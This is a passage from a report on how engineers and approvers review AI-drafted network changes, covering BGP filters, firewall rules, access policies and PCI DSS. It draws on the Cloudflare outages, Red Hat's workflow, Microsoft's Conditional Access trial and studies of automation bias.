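The ending "le 32" also allows every longer prefix inside the block, down to single addresses. There are two of length 25, four of length 26, and so on up to 256 of length 32. Including the original, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 prefixes instead of one.

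The extra 510 matter because routers use the most specific route they have. If a branch office of the customer announced 203.0.113.128/25 by mistake, the provider would send that office the traffic for half the block, even though the correct route was still there. If the provider used the same template for 2,000 such customers, those customers could together announce over a million routes, more than some routers can hold.

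**A syntax check** passes the line, because "le 32" is perfectly good syntax. It would have caught "le 33".

The filter may also pass a simulation. The customer currently announces only the /24, so if the engineer simulates today's announcements with both versions, the routes will be the same. The engineer has to check instead whether the filter would accept any announcement other than 203.0.113.0/24. Batfish can search for such an announcement and would immediately find one. But someone has to specify that the filter should accept only the /24, and if the same AI system writes both the filter and the test, it may well allow longer prefixes in both.

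**A staged rollout** would probably not reveal the fault, because the filter, like the retailer's over-wide port, breaks nothing at first. If the customer was already sending longer prefixes, somebody might notice the extra routes at the first stage. Otherwise, the fault would show only when the branch office makes its mistake.

A human reviewer can catch the error by comparing the line with the request, if they know what "le 32" does and haven't already checked dozens of filters that afternoon. They may also know why "le 32" is there. Some providers let customers announce a single address to request that the provider drop traffic to it during an attack, and a filter for that service has to accept longer prefixes. The AI system may have copied "le 32" from such a filter. A reviewer who knows that this customer hasn't bought the service will delete it, but one who has seen it in hundreds of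 older filters may think it looks normal.

Involving the person earlier may take less effort. Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, built a prototype called Clarify, which drafts routing policies and asks the user what an ambiguous request means. "Accept the customer's block", for example, is ambiguous, but a user could choose between accepting and rejecting 203.0.113.128/25 with little knowledge of the syntax. The researchers have so far tried Clarify only on a small set of artificial tasks.

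Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made a real mistake of this type in January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, trace it to the company's routing-policy automation, not to an AI draft. The company wanted its Miami router to stop announcing some addresses that belonged to its data centre in Bogotá, so it deleted one condition from each of nine rules, a change that Herdes and Strickx say "looks innocent at a glance". Removing a condition from a permissive rule makes it permit more, although deletions often look like tightening. Some of the shortened rules accepted any "internal" route, which on Juniper's software includes routes that Cloudflare had learned from other networks and passed around inside its own.

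The router began offering those routes to its neighbours, and other companies' traffic flowed into Miami. At the peak, Cloudflare discarded about 12 gigabits of it per second. An operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes. A before-and-after simulation would probably have worked better here than with the customer filter, because the routes already existed and the comparison would have shown them going to new places. Cloudflare has said it will add an automated check of routing policies to its change process.

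### What staged rollout adds after approval

Two larger outages at Cloudflare in late 2025 were caused by the opposite kind of fault, which an approver would have had little chance of spotting but a staged rollout would have exposed quickly. Neither outage report attributes the fault to an AI-drafted change.

Cloudflare (2025) describes the first outage, on 18 November, as its worst since 2019. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query elsewhere in the company to return duplicate rows. The query was used to build a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, and the duplicates pushed the file past a size limit in the software that handles customers' traffic. The software failed, and websites that used Cloudflare showed error pages for about three hours.

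The engineers were applying the database change gradually, but this did little good because the resulting file went to every machine on the network at once, and a new one followed every five minutes. While only part of the database had changed, some of the files were good and some were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the staff at first suspected an attack.

An approver who happened to know about another team's query might have stopped the permissions change. Nobody could have approved the file itself, because a program produced a new version every few minutes.

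The second outage came on 5 December. Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, and had started gradually changing how much of each web request its firewall could examine. An internal testing tool did not support the new size, so engineers switched it off. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they used a separate system, which sends a setting to all its servers within seconds. The setting triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the error affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

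A second person would have had little reason to object, because the tool had no effect on customers and the engineers followed a standard procedure that had worked several times before, although never on this type of rule. Applying the change to one small group of servers would have revealed the error almost at once.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages. Its *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that followed the two outages, explains that configuration had been exempt because the company wanted to be able to change it instantly. For software, the team that owns a service decides beforehand which measurements count as success or failure, how fast to proceed, and what to do if something goes wrong. The new version goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to some non-paying customers, and then to a growing share of the rest. If the measurements turn bad at any stage, the system automatically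 restores the old version.

By the spring of 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool called Snapstone that does the same for configuration, and reported that most internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once. It estimated that a file like November's would now affect no more than a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because both faults produced many errors within minutes, and such a system measures errors.

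Cloudflare also turned its engineering standards into short rules. An AI review checks each code change against them, and a change that seems to break one gets additional human review. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the faults behind both outages before release. They probably would have, but the company wrote some of them with those outages in mind, and the next fault may be one that no rule covers yet.

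An outage on 20 February 2026, before this work was complete, shows that applying changes gradually is not enough without automatic measurement. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new clean-up task was meant to remove only the address blocks that customers had asked to withdraw, but a mistake in its request for the list returned all the blocks. Code review and initial testing had gone well, but they focused on the steps a customer would take, while the task ran automatically.

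The task withdrew the blocks one after another, which gave people time to notice and stop it. When an engineer shut it down after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Full repair took about four more hours. Cloudflare now plans to limit how many blocks any program may withdraw in a few minutes, which would have prevented most of these withdrawals.

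Staging slows changes down, which matters when a company is trying to keep ahead of attackers, as Cloudflare was in December. It also gets harder as changes become more frequent. In one week in spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of a single system, often with several spreading across the network at once. If errors rise while three changes are partly released, someone has to work out which one caused them, and AI drafting is likely to make this situation more common.

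## Firewall rules: two human approvals in one workflow

A firewall rule is usually easier to review than a routing policy because it lists who may connect to what, and a reviewer can compare that list with the request. In September 2026 Red Hat, a business software company, published a workflow for such rules in *Build AI-assisted firewall workflows with Ansible Automation Platform*. An AI system drafts the rule, and people approve it at two separate points before it reaches a firewall. In the example, which is similar to the retailer's port, someone wants one machine to reach a database on port 5432.

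### From ticket to live firewall

The workflow connects four systems. ServiceNow, which many companies use for IT requests, holds the ticket and the change record. GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing files, holds the intended firewall configuration. A language model drafts the rules, and two Palo Alto Networks firewalls receive them. Red Hat's own product, Ansible Automation Platform (Ansible), carries information between the four and is the only part that connects to the firewalls.

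The requester's ticket has separate fields for the source address, destination address, protocol and port. Submitting it starts the process automatically.

Ansible first checks for drift, meaning any difference between the rules running on the firewalls and the copy in GitHub. Drift often means that somebody changed a firewall's rules by hand. If Ansible finds drift, it records this on the ticket, closes the ticket and stops, because the model might otherwise draft an addition to a configuration that no longer exists.

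If the two versions match, the model identifies which firewalls the traffic has to cross and which zones it passes between (a zone is a group of networks that a firewall treats alike). It returns the rules as structured data, in labelled fields, rather than as firewall commands. Red Hat tried three requests. In one, an existing rule covered part of the path, so the model proposed one rule on one firewall. In another, nothing covered the path, so it proposed rules on both firewalls. In the third, the firewall had no definition for the application that would use the port. The workflow stopped with a request for an engineer to define it, a step Red Hat deliberately left to a person.

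Ansible puts the proposed rules in a pull request with the model's analysis of the path and its reasons. An engineer has to approve the pull request. Ansible then creates a change request in ServiceNow, for which the model summarises the scope, risk, impact and plan for undoing the change. A change advisory board, which assesses proposed changes to running systems, has to approve this request.

Ansible deploys the rules and checks them only after that. If the deployment fails, Ansible restores the old configuration. If it succeeds, Ansible merges the pull request and closes the ticket. Red Hat merges after deploying, while many software teams merge first. Merging last keeps the main copy in GitHub identical to what is running, which the drift check relies on. Ansible also logs who ran each job, what the job did and how it ended.

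The model never connects to a firewall or handles a password, so it can propose a change but has no means of committing one.

### What the engineer and the board see

The engineer sees the drafted rule in a table, with the model's explanation. They can reject it if it lets in too many machines, uses the wrong zone or duplicates an existing rule. The original ticket is in ServiceNow, so the engineer may have to open it separately to compare it with the rule.

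The board sees a change request that describes the target firewall, the implementation steps and the rollback plan. It can refuse the change because it conflicts with another one, because the rollback plan is inadequate, or because the work is scheduled for the busiest shopping weekend of the year. Its members are less likely to examine an address range.

The engineer and the board can therefore catch different problems. But both read text drafted by the same model, so if the model misreads the ticket, both could miss the error unless one of them checks what the requester asked for. A simple improvement would be to copy the ticket's fields, unaltered, into the pull request and the change request, beside the drafted ones.

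Before copying the design, a company needs to decide who gives the second approval and when to check for drift. Red Hat mostly describes the second approval as the board's, but in one place an administrator gives it, and one person clicking a button is a weaker control than a group discussion. Red Hat's steps also include only one drift check, before the model drafts anything. If the board meets weekly, somebody could change the firewall by hand between the draft and the approval. Repeating the check just before deployment would catch that change.

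Red Hat demonstrated the workflow in a small lab with two virtual firewalls, a router, and two Linux containers that stood in for the client and the database. Red Hat, which sells the platform at the centre of the workflow, calls it faster and safer than doing the job by hand, but gives no figures for how long requests took, how many drafts were wrong or how often anyone refused one. The demonstration is good evidence that a company can connect these controls with products it can buy today, but it doesn't show how carefully engineers would review pull requests when they are tired and have already read dozens that week.

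### A prototype that gives the AI less to do

*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) describes a New York University prototype in which the AI only extracts the request. An administrator types a sentence, such as a request to let the web server reach the database during business hours. One AI agent matches the names in the sentence to entries in a catalogue of the company's machines and networks, and another fills in a record with fixed fields.

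Ordinary software, a compiler, then turns the record into Palo Alto commands, and it always produces the same commands from the same record. Reviewers can read the record instead of the commands, and rely on the translation as far as someone has tested the compiler. In Red Hat's design, fixed software also handles deployment, but the model has the larger job of tracing the path and deciding which firewalls need a new rule.

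The prototype has four automated checks, but only one can stop a rule. Two linters, programs that look for suspicious patterns, warn about problems such as invalid port numbers. A "safety gate" rejects any rule that lets every source reach every destination, or that lacks a zone, source, destination or protocol. After the software writes the commands, the network simulator Batfish checks that they are valid and refer only to things that exist, but it too only produces warnings. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli have left a more useful check, of which machines could now reach which others, for future work.

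The researchers tested the prototype on requests they had written themselves, for invented networks. A request passed only if it produced exactly the expected record and commands, and about 85% passed. At that rate, a real company's team with 40 requests a week would get about six drafts that differed from the right answer. Some of those might be harmless, because any difference in the text counted as a failure. Most failures came from subtle ambiguities in the requests or unusual features of Palo Alto's syntax. The ambiguities are more worrying, since a wrong guess about what someone meant can produce a rule that looks correct.

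Outdated catalogue entries can also make the AI's rules wrong. If the entry for "Finance" still includes networks that the department left two years ago, the rule will be wrong even if the AI picks the right entry. In Help Net Security's *Turning plain language into firewall rules*, Rob Rodriguez of the firewall-management company FireMon says that large companies' catalogues often contain such old address groups. He recommends automated checks that flag stale or overlapping entries and require someone to clean them up or confirm them before a rule can use them.

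### Moving a whole firewall to another make

When a company replaces its firewalls with another manufacturer's, somebody has to translate all the existing rules. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cross-Vendor Firewall Configuration Migration* (Zaman, 2026), a study published by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, compares Claude and ChatGPT on this work. It uses a single migration task, chosen to be representative. One task can reveal the kinds of mistakes these models make, but not how often they make them or which model a company should trust with its own firewalls.

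Unlike a request, a migration may involve hundreds of rules at once, most of them without a ticket, so the reviewer has to compare the new configuration with the old one. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli point out that some firewalls can recognise which application is sending traffic, and that a rule relying on this may become a plain port rule on another make. For example, the old firewall might let only genuine database traffic through port 5432, while the new one lets through anything that uses that port. The addresses and port number are the same in both versions, so a reviewer who compares them line by line will find nothing wrong. A simulation that looks only at addresses and ports could miss the change too.

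An expert in both makes of firewall would recognise the problem, but is unlikely to stay alert through 600 rules. Fixed software could help by first listing the rules that had relied on application recognition, so that the expert could start with those.

### A /24 that became a /16

Suppose the finance department's computers have the addresses 10.20.30.0/24, and someone files a ticket to give them access to a database. The AI system drafts a rule that allows a wider range of source addresses.

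```
ticket:  source 10.20.30.0/24   destination 10.50.1.10/32   TCP 5432
draft:   source 10.20.0.0/16    destination 10.50.1.10/32   TCP 5432
```

A /24 covers 256 addresses, while a /16 leaves 16 bits free and covers 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The draft therefore admits 65,280 more addresses than requested, perhaps including those of the warehouse scanners and the visitors' wifi. The AI system may have found a catalogue entry called "Finance" from when the department shared the whole /16 with everyone else.

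| Check or approver | Would it catch the /16? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Red Hat's drift check** | No | It runs before there is a draft |
| **The prototype's linters and safety gate** | No | A /16 is a valid range, and narrower than "any" |
| **The prototype's Batfish check** | No | The commands are valid and the catalogue entry exists |
| **Engineer who approves the pull request** | Should do | The range is in the table, and the ticket has the right one |
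| **Change advisory board** | Perhaps | A member would have to compare the range with the ticket |
| **Connection test after deployment** | No | Finance can reach the database, as requested |
| **Six-monthly review of firewall rules** | Perhaps | The rule has a real business reason, so it may look fine |

Catching the error depends almost entirely on the engineer. The model's explanation, that the rule lets the finance network reach the database, would sound right for either range, so the engineer has to notice that the prefix length has changed from /24 to /16.

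Software could check the addresses more reliably than a human reviewer. A few lines of code could reject any drafted rule that contains an address not in the ticket. Neither Red Hat nor Taghiyev and Aslanbayli describe such a check, but it would be easy to add to Red Hat's workflow because the ticket already has the source in its own field. If the request is only a sentence about "finance", the software has nothing to compare the draft with, which is a good reason to make requesters fill in a form.

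The check wouldn't help if the requester had typed the /16 by mistake, because the ticket and the rule would agree. A person would have to ask why finance needs 65,536 addresses. Rodriguez recommends analysing, before deployment, which new paths a rule would open. An approver who reads "65,280 more addresses can now reach this database" is more likely to object than one who reads "/16". He also says experienced teams require stricter approval for rules that touch regulated data or critical applications, in effect putting them in a higher risk tier.

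### What the payment-card standard requires

If the database holds card numbers, the company has to follow PCI DSS, the standard that governed the retailer's change. The current version is 4.0.1, the only one the PCI Security Standards Council has supported since the end of 2024.

The /16 range would break the standard even if the engineer and the board had both approved it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires a company to allow only necessary traffic into the part of its network that handles card data, and to deny all other traffic. An assessor who noticed the range could object to it even if the paperwork was complete.

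The company must also protect its firewall configuration files from unauthorised changes and keep them consistent with the running configuration. The council expressly includes configurations stored as code, so the requirement covers the copy in GitHub. Red Hat's drift check would be useful evidence of compliance if someone fixes the drift it finds.

PCI DSS requires a reviewer other than the "originating code author" only for software that a company develops, or has developed, for its own use, and only when people review the code by hand. That reviewer must know secure coding, and management must approve the code before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so such a change normally involves three people.

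The council requires "authorized parties" to approve a firewall rule but does not say they must be different from the author. It advises that approvers be independent of the people who manage the configuration, but this is guidance on good practice, not a requirement. Under a separate requirement, companies must divide roles between test and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A small team in which one person does several jobs can use other safeguards, such as separate accounts for each role.

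The scripts that send tickets to the model and deploy its rules may count as custom software if the company wrote them. An independent reviewer would then have to check each change to the scripts, but not necessarily each rule they deploy. This priority is reasonable because a mistake in a script could affect every later rule. The standing instructions that the scripts give the model should get the same review, whether or not an assessor would call them code.

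### Who is the author of an AI draft?

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a deployment script, reads the result and approves it. On a literal reading, the AI system is the author, so the engineer's approval counts as independent review. PCI DSS doesn't settle whether this is acceptable. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the PCI Security Standards Council asked companies whether any requirements need attention because of AI. The consultation ran from June to July, and the council is using the answers to decide whether to revise the standard.

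The literal reading has some merit. People often overlook mistakes in their own writing, and an engineer who didn't write the draft has at least some distance from it.

But the literal reading defeats the purposes of the approval rule. An engineer who wanted a secret way into the network could ask an AI system for one and approve it alone. The approval rule would also catch fewer honest mistakes. An engineer who typed "let finance reach the database" knows which computers they had in mind, and may assume the drafted firewall rule refers to those computers.

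As in separation of duties generally, the engineer who submits an AI draft should count as its author, and so should anyone else who shaped the request or edited the draft. In Red Hat's workflow, that makes the requester an author. The engineer who first sees the rule in the pull request can act as a reviewer, but if they change the rule, another person should read the change. The board's approval is a poor substitute for that review, since its members may never read the rule. Their role is closer to the management approval that the council requires for code.

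The software won't necessarily stop an engineer from filing a ticket and then approving the resulting change. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but in Red Hat's workflow Ansible opens the pull request, so that rule doesn't apply to the engineer who filed the ticket. The company would have to add a check that compares the name on the ticket with the name on the approval.

An assessor might accept a looser definition for now. A company should still write its definition down before the first audit, because one written afterwards will look like an excuse.

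### When there is no time for two approvals

Waiting for two approvals can be dangerous when attackers are about to use a newly found flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes companies racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and a bug in Java, which many large companies rely on. The report also cites a warning from Google that attackers use language models to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs. A company that delays a patch until next week's board meeting may therefore give attackers a week to exploit the flaw.

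Patching in a hurry also carries risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit organizations including Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage occurred because patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart as expected. The NSA had referred to scheduled routine maintenance.

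Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started deploying in the summer, which doesn't sound like hurried patching. On the public evidence, urgent patching explains one of the outages, according to one official, and no one has connected any of them to an AI-drafted firewall rule.

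PCI DSS does not exempt emergencies from its change-control requirement, and the council recommends that companies approve every firewall change before making it. For scripts on payment pages, however, the council's guidance allows authorisation soon afterwards if getting it beforehand is impractical. Companies therefore need a faster way to approve emergency firewall changes, perhaps through an on-call engineer who isn't making the change, with the board reviewing it the next day.

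How much checking an urgent rule needs depends on whether it blocks or allows traffic. Blocking access to a vulnerable server while the team tests a patch may stop a service, but people will notice quickly, and removing the rule will restore it. A mistake in a rule that allows traffic can go unnoticed for months. One quick approval seems enough for most urgent blocks, but an urgent opening should also have an expiry time. Palo Alto firewalls can attach a schedule to a rule, and the New York prototype already drafts such schedules. If an opening closes after 24 hours unless someone approves it properly, an unnoticed mistake won't last long. Blocks should not have an expiry time, because the traffic might return before anyone has patched the server.

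In Red Hat's workflow, an emergency change that someone typed straight into a firewall would show up as drift at the next request, so the team couldn't forget about it. But the drift would also halt all other requests until somebody updated GitHub, and the quickest way to do that is to copy the live rules across without reading them. The unreviewed change would then become the official version, and later drift checks would flag any difference from it. The GitHub update needs its own review, by someone other than the engineer who made the emergency change.

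## Access policies: a randomised trial of administrators working with AI suggestions

Unlike firewall rules, which apply to machines, access policies apply mainly to people and can set the conditions under which they may sign in. Microsoft sells an AI agent that suggests such policies, and has tested it in a randomised trial with 162 administrators. The trial provides good evidence about whether AI suggestions help people do this work, but very little about whether people notice when a suggestion is wrong.

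### If-then rules for signing in

Many companies manage staff accounts in Microsoft Entra, where access policies are called conditional access policies. Each is an if-then rule. In an example from Microsoft's *Plan a Conditional Access deployment*, anyone in Finance who opens the payroll application must use an approved device and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone.

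If no policy applies to a sign-in, Entra allows it. Suppose a company's only payroll policy requires multifactor authentication from Finance. A salesperson, or a thief who has the salesperson's password, can then open payroll with just that password unless the payroll application itself blocks them. Finance won't notice, because its own sign-ins work as intended.

The remedy is another policy that blocks everyone except Finance from payroll. If the person drafting it forgets the exception, Finance can't pay salaries. If they select every application instead of payroll alone, they may lock out the administrators who would have to fix the mistake. Microsoft therefore recommends exempting a few emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts, from the policies.

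A lockout brings complaints within minutes. An exposed account, like an over-wide firewall port, can go unnoticed for months.

### How Microsoft ran the trial

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 identity administrators, people who manage accounts and access, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 80% had more than three years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 79 to receive the AI agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of adding the agent to those tools.

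Everyone worked on the same simulated small organisation, which they could look at but not change, and entered their answers in a survey. They had four tasks:

- **Merge policies.** Find two similar policies that could become one. Each correctly identified policy earned half a point.
- **Find missing policies.** Compare the organisation with a list of recommended policies and name those it lacked.
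- **Plan a rollout.** Choose which groups of staff should get a new policy first, and which later. A language model marked the plans against a scoring guide.
- **Add new users.** Find the new staff whom the existing policies didn't cover, and add them. An answer earned the full point if it had the right policy and at least half of the right people.

The researchers scored answers about the missing policies with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and omissions. F1 is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of answers given plus the number of policies actually missing. If five policies were missing and someone gave four answers, two of them correct, the score would be 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

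The scoring for new users was lenient. If eight new employees needed protection, an administrator who added four of them got full marks, even though the other four were still exposed.

### The results by task

| Task | Score without the agent | Score with the agent | Reported gain in accuracy | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge policies** | 0.44 | 0.60 | 51% | 60% |
| **Find missing policies** | 0.15 | 0.46 | 204% | 31% |
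| **Plan a rollout** | 0.72 | 0.85 | 18% | 37% |
| **Add new users** | 0.49 | 0.76 | 54% | 45% |
| **All four (out of 4)** | 1.80 | 2.66 | 48% | 43% |

The 48% is the rise in the average total, from 1.80 points to 2.66. The 204% gain on missing policies looks large partly because administrators without the agent scored so low. They spent less than five minutes on that task, and many may have given up. In points, the gain on missing policies (0.31) was only slightly larger than the gain on adding users (0.27).

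The gain on merging policies is larger than the two scores in the table suggest, because Bono and colleagues adjusted it for experience. Random assignment had given the group with the agent slightly too few people with one to three years' experience and all five of those with less than a year. Experience made no significant difference to the other results.

The 43% saving compares the time taken with the agent to an estimate of how long the group without it would have needed to do equally well. On average, the administrators took about 62 minutes without the agent and 40 with it, a saving of 35%. But the group without the agent also scored lower, so the researchers fitted a straight line to that group's times and scores and extended it to the other group's average score. This gave an estimate of about 71 minutes, and the saving from 71 minutes to 40 is 43%.

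This estimate is less reliable than the plain comparison. It assumes that administrators without the agent would have scored higher if they had spent longer, but those who took longer may also have been more careful. For merging policies and adding users, the researchers compared only people who answered correctly. About half of one group and three-quarters of the other added the right users, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the people compared were alike. The agent clearly saved time, but 35% is the safer figure.

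All three researchers work for Microsoft, and the trial tested the four tasks the agent was designed to do. Random assignment protects the main comparison whoever runs the trial, so there is little reason to doubt that the agent helped on these tasks. It might help much less with a request it wasn't built for, such as giving auditors access to one folder for two weeks.

### Did anyone catch a wrong suggestion?

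Bono and colleagues do not report how many of the agent's suggestions were wrong or how often administrators accepted a wrong one. They acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance.

Administrators with the agent averaged only 0.46 on finding missing policies, and the scores don't show why. The agent's list may have been poor and they copied it, or it may have been good and they misread or ignored it. Microsoft could find out by scoring the agent's suggestions separately. It could also repeat the trial with errors planted in some suggestions and count how many of the faulty ones the administrators reject.

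An AI system can improve people's work even if they catch almost none of its mistakes. If administrators working alone get 50 answers out of 100 right, and an agent gets 90 right, they can raise their score to 90 by accepting all of its answers, without catching any of its ten errors. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports a similar result in medicine. AI help raised a measure of how well readers distinguished normal scans from abnormal ones from 69% to 90%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the AI system missed a finding, the readers agreed with it in 70% of cases.

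The trial therefore tested a way of producing policies. As with any AI draft, the administrator who submitted the answer counts as its maker, and nobody else had the job of reviewing or approving it. The freelancers also had less reason to be careful than a company's own staff. Microsoft paid them $35 to $85 for completing the tasks, with the most going to those who were both fast and accurate, and a bad answer could not lock anybody out.

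### Reviewing a suggestion in the product

Outside the trial, the agent normally runs once a day. It looks for new users and applications that no policy covers, and for policies that could be merged. Microsoft says the agent doesn't change an existing policy until an administrator approves the suggestion.

According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent*, the administrator sees a summary of the policy with the agent's reasoning, and a graph of the sign-ins the policy would affect. For a change to an existing policy, the administrator can also open a list of every detail that would change. They can apply the suggestion, hide it for 14 days, or mark it as reviewed without applying it, and can leave notes for colleagues.

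The most useful item is probably the list of people affected, because the administrator can check it without relying on the agent's explanation. If the agent proposes multifactor authentication for eight accounts, an administrator who knows the company may see that two belong to warehouse scanners, which cannot answer a prompt on a phone.

Staff with one of two "reader" roles can see the suggestions but not act on them. According to Microsoft, only a Conditional Access Administrator, a Security Administrator or a Global Administrator can approve one. Someone with the authority to approve a suggestion may not have seen the evidence for it. Some suggestions draw on alerts from Defender, Microsoft's security monitoring product. *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that administrators without permission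 to open those alerts can still act on the suggestion. They have to trust the agent's summary because they cannot check it against the alerts.

Ordinarily, one administrator can read a suggestion and apply it with a click. A company that wants a second person involved can have the agent file each suggestion as a change request in ServiceNow, which Red Hat's firewall workflow also uses. Microsoft labels this feature a preview, so it may change substantially before release. Once somebody approves the request, the agent can make the change by itself. The company would also need to stop administrators from applying suggestions directly, or they could easily avoid the second approval.

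The audit log may not show who approved a policy, because it records the agent's actions under the agent's own identity or, in some older installations, under the name of whoever switched the agent on. An auditor may need the change request or the notes to identify the approver.

### Report-only mode

The agent creates every new policy in report-only mode. Microsoft says Entra then evaluates the policy at each sign-in and logs the result, but doesn't enforce it. Suppose a new policy would block old sign-in methods that don't support multifactor authentication, and an office printer still uses one to email scanned documents. Entra will log a failure every time the printer signs in, but the scans will still arrive. The administrator can replace the printer or exempt it before turning the policy on.

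The report-only log is better evidence than a reading of the draft, because it comes from the company's own staff and machines. However, Entra doesn't require a second proof of identity in report-only mode, so the log shows who would have needed to provide one but not whether they could have. Someone who never set up their phone looks the same in the log as someone who did. The log also covers only people who sign in during the test. The policy impact graph goes back a month at most, so it may leave out a contractor who signs in once a quarter.

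Report-only mode also reveals lockouts better than it reveals exposed accounts. If a policy leaves out the sales department by mistake, Entra logs those sign-ins as "not applied", the same result it gives for people the company exempted on purpose. The administrator has to look through these sign-ins for people the policy should have covered.

New policies go through report-only mode automatically, but changes to existing policies, including mergers of two policies, do not. When an administrator approves a change, it applies to the policy itself, which may already be in force and have staff depending on it. Microsoft sensibly advises making a report-only copy with the proposed changes first and comparing its results with those of the original, but administrators have to choose to do this.

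Phased rollout follows report-only mode and extends a policy to groups of staff in stages. In Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, the agent proposes five phases, starting with small groups where a mistake would do little harm. An administrator edits the plan, starts it and moves it from one phase to the next. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase, the rollout pauses automatically.

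That limit will catch a policy that locks out a whole department in an early phase, but it may miss one that locks out the payroll team in the last phase, if the team's 30 failed sign-ins are among 1,000 that day. A policy that is too weak will also pass every phase, because it blocks nobody.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Microsoft reports that the agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer each month, so an administrator who uses it may see a suggestion most working days. Microsoft also reports that 73% of customers using the agent have made meaningful improvements to their security, but it gives no figure for wrong suggestions. If one in 50 were wrong, an administrator who read 26 a month would see a wrong one about every two months. Between mistakes, approving suggestions without reading them carefully would have the same result as careful review and take less time.

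Over-reliance can grow this way even in people who know that AI systems make mistakes. It was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 interview study of 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch a company's systems for attacks.

Attention is also part of the problem. People searching images for a target miss it far more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that it has proved hard to reduce. In cancer screening and baggage checks, well under 1% of images contain a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). An administrator looking for one missing exemption in 50 sound suggestions is in a similar position,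 though the size of the effect may differ because reading a policy isn't the same as searching an X-ray.

### Experiments with planted errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which AI answers are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to insert errors deliberately. Some of the clearest trials that did this involved doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the researchers gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

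Other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases, though only three had errors. If the whole loss came from those three, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

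These doctors, like Microsoft's administrators, were producing an answer with AI help. The task in *EduPanel* (2026) was closer to review. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

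The closest parallel to a configuration that passes its syntax check comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Most rated their Python skill as intermediate. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automated checks did not detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

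So a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is sound. The time they spent on the task was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference may be the time it took to repair the code, but a company should still be suspicious of an approval given after 20 seconds.

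Skill helps, but not enough to make senior review safe by itself. The seven self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

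### What reduced the effect

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating averaged assessments by three AI models from different families.

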